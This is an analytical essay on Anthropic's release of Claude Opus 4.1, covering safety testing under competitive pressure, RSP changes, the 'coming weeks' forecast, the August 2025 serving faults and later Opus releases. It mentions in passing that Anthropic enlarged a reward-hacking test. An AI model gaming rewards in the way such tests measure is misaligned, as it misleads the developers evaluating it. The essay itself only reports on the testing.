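Anthropic also became less dependent on single customers. According to the Sacra profile, no customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%. A year earlier, two had provided more than that. Cursor reduced its own dependence by building a coding model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

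Opus 4.1 should not be credited with any of this, because Anthropic released stronger models within months and Claude Code's rise owed much to them. The later figures show that the fears in August were exaggerated, but Anthropic could not have known this when it chose the release date.

### Whether competition shortened the testing

The RSP did not require new tests for so small an update, so the shortened round neither shows that Anthropic rushed nor rules it out. Anthropic could have run the same tests even if no rival release had been coming. If the policy had required a comprehensive assessment, which takes weeks, a rushed company would have had to break the rule or miss its release date, and outsiders might have noticed. Without that requirement, Anthropic could cut as much testing as it liked and outsiders would have had no way to tell.

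Anthropic's testing choices are slightly more informative. Outsiders tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but Anthropic arranged no new government tests for Opus 4.1, and it relied on automated tests partly because they were quick. Both choices are consistent with a deadline, but they would also make sense if Anthropic thought the model barely differed from one that outsiders had examined in May. The test results mostly supported that view.

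Some of the work suggests that Anthropic wasn't rushing. It enlarged the samples in one of its reward-hacking tests and corrected two errors from the May system card, which a company in a great hurry might have left for later. Evidence that Anthropic had cancelled a planned test, or a staff member's account of pressure to finish, would be better evidence of haste, but neither has come out.

A policy change three months earlier deserves at least as much suspicion as the shortened tests. On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that would apply to Opus 4 and later to Opus 4.1. According to Anthropic's change log, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

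Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing several months before the launch, when the company had less to gain from an easier standard. Nothing in the log refers to competition, and the timing is again the only evidence that it played a part.

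### Staying competitive and racing

Anthropic made its fullest argument for keeping up with its rivals in version 3.0 of the RSP, six months after Opus 4.1. It described a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. It argued that if one developer stops to add safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

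A simple example shows the problem. Suppose two developers each choose between further testing and immediate release, and score the outcomes like this:

| | Rival tests further | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| You test further | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 1 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You release now | 4 for you, 1 for the rival | 2 for you, 2 for the rival |

Releasing now gets you one point more than testing first, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and get 2, although both would get 3 if they tested. If you promise to test no matter what and the rival doesn't follow, you get 1. A promise to test only if the rival does the same could get both of you to 3, provided each can check what the other is doing.

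Anthropic describes its earlier policy as closer to the unconditional promise. Version 3.0 has an appendix on competitors that makes conditional promises about highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument for their own, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

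These promises leave a large gap. If Anthropic is level with two other developers and one of them has poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not ahead and not all its competitors are careful. The pressure to cut corners is probably also greatest in a close race like this. Anthropic argues that pausing alone in such a race would not make the world safer, but concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

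The opposing charge is that a company that reasons this way joins the race it warns about. Each release gives competitors a reason to hurry, and they can cite it to justify their own releases, just as Anthropic cites theirs. The Verge's remark that OpenAI sometimes moved its dates in response to rivals suggests that this can happen. Anthropic says it wants to avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety, but a developer that always has to keep up can contribute to one without intending to. The need to stay competitive better justifies having a leading model than releasing a particular update in a particular week.

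Little was at stake in either argument for Opus 4.1, because the update was too minor to change OpenAI's plans much, especially two days before a launch it had already prepared, or to decide whether Anthropic survived as a business. More testing would also have caused little delay. If Anthropic had repeated May's two-day session with a biosecurity expert after everything else was ready, and written it up promptly, Opus 4.1 could have come out on about the same day as GPT-5.

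## What followed the release, and whether the promise was kept

When Anthropic released Opus 4.1, it forecast "substantially larger improvements to our models in the coming weeks". It released a stronger and much cheaper model 55 days later, so on an ordinary reading it barely kept the promise. On a stricter reading, it took 111 days to deliver what it had promised.

### What would count as keeping it

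"Our models" could mean all the Claude models or only Opus, the line Anthropic was updating that day. The plural suggests all of them. Anthropic didn't promise a new Opus, though customers who had just moved to Opus 4.1 might have hoped for one.

It is natural to compare the promised "substantially larger" improvements with Opus 4.1, which was announced in the same post and added two points on SWE-bench Verified. The result also depends on whether a new model is measured against its own predecessor or against the best Claude model already on sale, since a mid-priced model can be far ahead of the previous mid-priced model but barely ahead of Opus.

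"Weeks" has no fixed upper limit, but most people would start saying "months" after about eight weeks, which, counting from 5 August, ended on 30 September. Anthropic also wrote only that it *planned* these releases, so a delay would not have made its statement false.

### What Anthropic released

The last column gives the cost of a job with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, the same job used earlier to compare Opus 4.1 with GPT-5.

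| Date in 2025 | Days after Opus 4.1 | Release | SWE-bench Verified | Price per million tokens, input/output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | 0 | Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | $15/$75 | $2.25 |
| 12 August | 7 | Longer context window for Sonnet 4 | No new score | $3/$15, more for long prompts | $0.45 |
| 29 September | 55 | Sonnet 4.5 | About 77% | $3/$15 | $0.45 |
| 15 October | 71 | Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | $1/$5 | $0.15 |
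| 24 November | 111 | Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | $5/$25 | $0.75 |

A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) describes a fivefold increase to a million tokens, enough for more than 75,000 lines of code. At first, only customers in high spending tiers or with custom limits could use it. Prompts above 200,000 tokens cost twice as much per input token, so a 250,000-token prompt cost $1.50 instead of 75 cents. It's doubtful whether the model itself had improved, since Anthropic had already offered windows of this size to selected customers, as Willison (2025) pointed out under the same title.

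Sonnet 4.5 was a new model, and a large advance on Sonnet 4 in some areas. It scored 61.4% on OSWorld, a test of operating an ordinary computer, compared with 42.2% for Sonnet 4 four months earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* also reported that experts in finance, law, medicine and science found it much better than older models, including Opus 4.1. Anthropic recommended the new model "for all uses", the same words it had used for Opus 4.1 eight weeks before. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model could work alone for 30 hours, up from seven for Opus 4. Those figures measure how long the models kept working, and are weak evidence of how hard a task they could finish.

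Sonnet 4.5 scored two to three points higher than Opus 4.1 in coding, at a price four fifths lower. The gain was hardly more than Opus 4.1 had made over Opus 4, and small enough to be partly chance. Sonnet 4.5's score is usually quoted as 77.2%, but Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* gives 80.9% for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic put that model 4.3 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5, which implies 76.6%. Anthropic may have compared different runs or settings, but the gain over Opus 4.1 is between two and three points with either score.

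Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, made the fall in price even clearer. Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* gives its score as 73.3%, 1.2 points below that of Opus 4.1, and the model cost a fifteenth as much. Ten weeks after Opus 4.1 came out, customers who only needed its level of performance on this kind of coding problem had little reason to pay for Opus 4.1.

Opus 4.5 is the only release in the table that was far ahead of Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified. It led by 6.4 points, or 32 more problems solved, whereas Opus 4.1 had solved ten more than its predecessor. The benchmark's faults make the lead more impressive. If the highest achievable score is 83.6%, as estimated from OpenAI's audit, Opus 4.5 gained 70% of the 9.1 points that Opus 4.1 had left to gain.

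Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* also reports that the model, at medium effort, matched Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. If Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,000 tokens for a job, the output would cost 15 cents. Opus 4.5 would write 2,400 tokens, which would cost six cents despite its higher price per token.

### The verdict under each reading

| What has to arrive | First release to qualify | Days | Within eight weeks? |
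|---|---|---|---|
| A major improvement to any Claude model | Longer context for Sonnet 4 | 7 | Yes |
| A new model far ahead of its own predecessor | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | Yes, by one day |
| A new model far ahead of Opus 4.1 in coding | Opus 4.5 | 111 | No |

The middle row seems the fairest. Anthropic wrote about improvements to its models in general, and the new model's 19-point gain on one test is substantially larger than the update's biggest gain, which was about four points. But if "the coming weeks" means six at most, Anthropic was 13 days late.

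Anthropic gave no probability for its forecast, but a customer could have chosen one and scored it later with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A customer who was 80% confident on 5 August that the promised improvement would arrive by the end of September would get a very good score of 0.04 if Sonnet 4.5 counts, but 0.64 if only Opus 4.5 does. Which score applies depends on what counts as the improvement, which Anthropic never defined.

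When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, it again used the phrase "in the coming weeks", this time for when it expected to bring models of the class of Claude Mythos Preview to all customers. Mythos Preview was a more capable model then limited to a few organisations. This statement was easier to check than the earlier one because Anthropic named the class of model, said who would get it, and explained that the wait was due to such models needing stronger safeguards against hacking.

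Anthropic's retirement schedule suggests that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, 12 days later. If Fable 5 was the promised model, "the coming weeks" meant less than two weeks in 2026 and about eight in 2025, a range too wide for customers to plan much around.

### Why announce it two days before GPT-5

The forecast was useful to customers, because a company about to spend weeks adapting its software to one model would want to know that a better one was close. Anthropic's later account of that summer's service faults shows that it already had servers set up for the longer context window on 5 August, when it made the forecast.

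The promise could also persuade customers not to switch to a rival. Suppose a company would save $500 a day by moving from Opus 4.1 to GPT-5, but would have to spend $20,000 on retesting its software. If a better and cheaper Claude model would soon make the move unnecessary, waiting is worthwhile if that model arrives within 40 days. After 55 days the company would have lost $27,500 in savings, and after 111 days $55,500. Anthropic's wording was compatible with all of these dates, so customers had a reason to wait but did not know for how long.

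Announcing a better product early can also hurt sales of the current one. Anthropic ran little risk of that with Opus 4.1, because existing customers could easily upgrade from Opus 4 at the same price and gained nothing by waiting.

Nobody has published evidence on how many customers waited. Cursor and JetBrains didn't wait, since both made GPT-5 their default when it launched. Anthropic may have meant the promise mainly to inform customers, but its vagueness helped the company. Adding "by the end of September" would have made the promise far more useful to customers.

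### The service faults of August and September

While customers waited, many found that Claude had got worse. On 17 September Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in how it ran its models, only one of which affected Opus 4.1.

That fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. In a notice at the time, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic said that some Opus 4.1 requests were affected from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, which Willison (2025) calculated as 56.5 hours in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.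 Anthropic warned of lower intelligence, malformed answers and trouble with tools in Claude Code. It has not said what share of Opus 4.1 requests went wrong.

The other two faults mainly hit cheaper models:

| Fault | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers meant for the longer context window | Sonnet 4 | 5 August until the fix of 4 September, with the last rollout on 18 September |
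| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Most likely token dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August, with fixes between 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could get poor answers for a whole session while another noticed nothing.

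The dropped-token fault came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those, and the compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. If that token had a probability of 95%, the software had to choose among tokens that shared the remaining 5%. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem, and Anthropic removed the workaround in August, believing it had fixed the cause.

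Opus 4.1 may have had further problems that nobody explained. In an update of 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) says the company was still monitoring reports that the model had degraded. Three days later Anthropic saw no ongoing issues, and the postmortem lists no fault in Opus 4.1 after 28 August. The later complaints may have reflected ordinary variation, or users' suspicion after a bad week.

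Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a model could produce a stray character and still finish the task. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the overall score. If a fault cuts a model's success rate from 75% to 37.5% on 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.3 points, well within SWE-bench Verified's two-point standard error. If it affects 16% of requests, the score falls by six points. A developer could detect that drop, but only by testing on the same servers that customers use, which Anthropic wasn't doing continuously.

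Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search, because engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The symptoms differed between models and platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the live service, and better tools for following up complaints. Mike Hearn, a software developer, criticized this plan in a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). He noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and said the company was simply relying more on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler fault, which a narrow test of token selection might have caught before release, but such a test would not have found misrouted traffic.

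Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a worse model. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, and the postmortem supports the denial by giving a specific technical cause for each fault. Willison (2025) called it "really unfortunate" that the faults coincided with the arrival of GPT-5, which he considered the first serious rival to Claude for coding in over a year. Anyone who compared Opus 4.1 with GPT-5 in the last week of August may have been using a faulty server.

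### The same model can give worse answers

In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had deteriorated, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere drift could happen (reproduced in Willison, 2024). The August faults showed that it could happen, because some of Opus 4.1's answers were worse during those 56.5 hours even though its name, weights and published scores stayed the same. Customers who used it through Amazon's or Google's cloud services were not affected, so the same model was better from one supplier than from another on the same day.

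Anthropic had similar trouble in the spring of 2026, this time in its products. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March to cut delays. A bug then kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Developers who used the API directly were unaffected.

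Anthropic had tested the length instruction for weeks without seeing a problem. After complaints, it ran a broader set of tests and found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction apparently lowered performance by about as much as the whole update from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 had raised it, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been open with users about the decline.

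A customer can guard against this by running a few dozen of its own tasks with known answers every day, through the same supplier and product that its staff use. With 50 tasks and a usual success rate near 80%, the standard error of one day's result is about 5.7 points. A fall to 60% would be obvious the same day, while a fall to 77% would take weeks of results to confirm.

### Smaller and more frequent updates

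Krieger had said Anthropic was too focused on big upgrades, and the company did start releasing Opus models more often. More than 14 months separated Opus 3 from Opus 4, but from Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic released a new Opus about every 60 days. The 2026 dates below for Opus 4.6, 5 and 5.5 are inferred from *Model deprecations*, where Anthropic promises to keep each current Opus model for at least a year after its release.

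| Model | Release | Days since the previous Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

Updates became more frequent, but not all of them were small. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.5 by 190 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, which means it would win about 75% of head-to-head comparisons. Techzine concluded from Opus 4.6's large gains that the version numbers aren't a reliable guide to progress. It also complained that Anthropic had changed its benchmarks so often that its own results could no longer be compared directly.

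Opus 4.8 was closer to what Krieger had described. Anthropic told users to expect "a modest but tangible improvement" and kept the price of Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found it refreshing that an AI company would call its own release minor. Anthropic did claim one large gain, that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to fail to mention flaws in its own code. A benchmark that only counts finished tasks could easily fail to show this gain.

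In August 2025 Anthropic had been less direct, leaving the word "incremental" out of the announcement that most customers would have read.

### The retirement of Opus 4.1

Anthropic told developers on 5 June 2026 that it would retire Opus 4.1, and retired it on 5 August, exactly a year after its release. It gave 61 days' notice, one more than its minimum, and recommended Opus 4.8, which costs a third as much per token. Requests for Opus 4.1 on the platforms Anthropic runs now return an error. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google's service, so some customers may have kept access longer.

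Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5, the model that arguably fulfilled the promise, on 30 November 2026 and plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. The company acknowledges that retirements cut researchers off from models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again. Anthropic retired Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, so outsiders can no longer compare it with Opus 4.1 through the company's API to measure how much the update improved on it.
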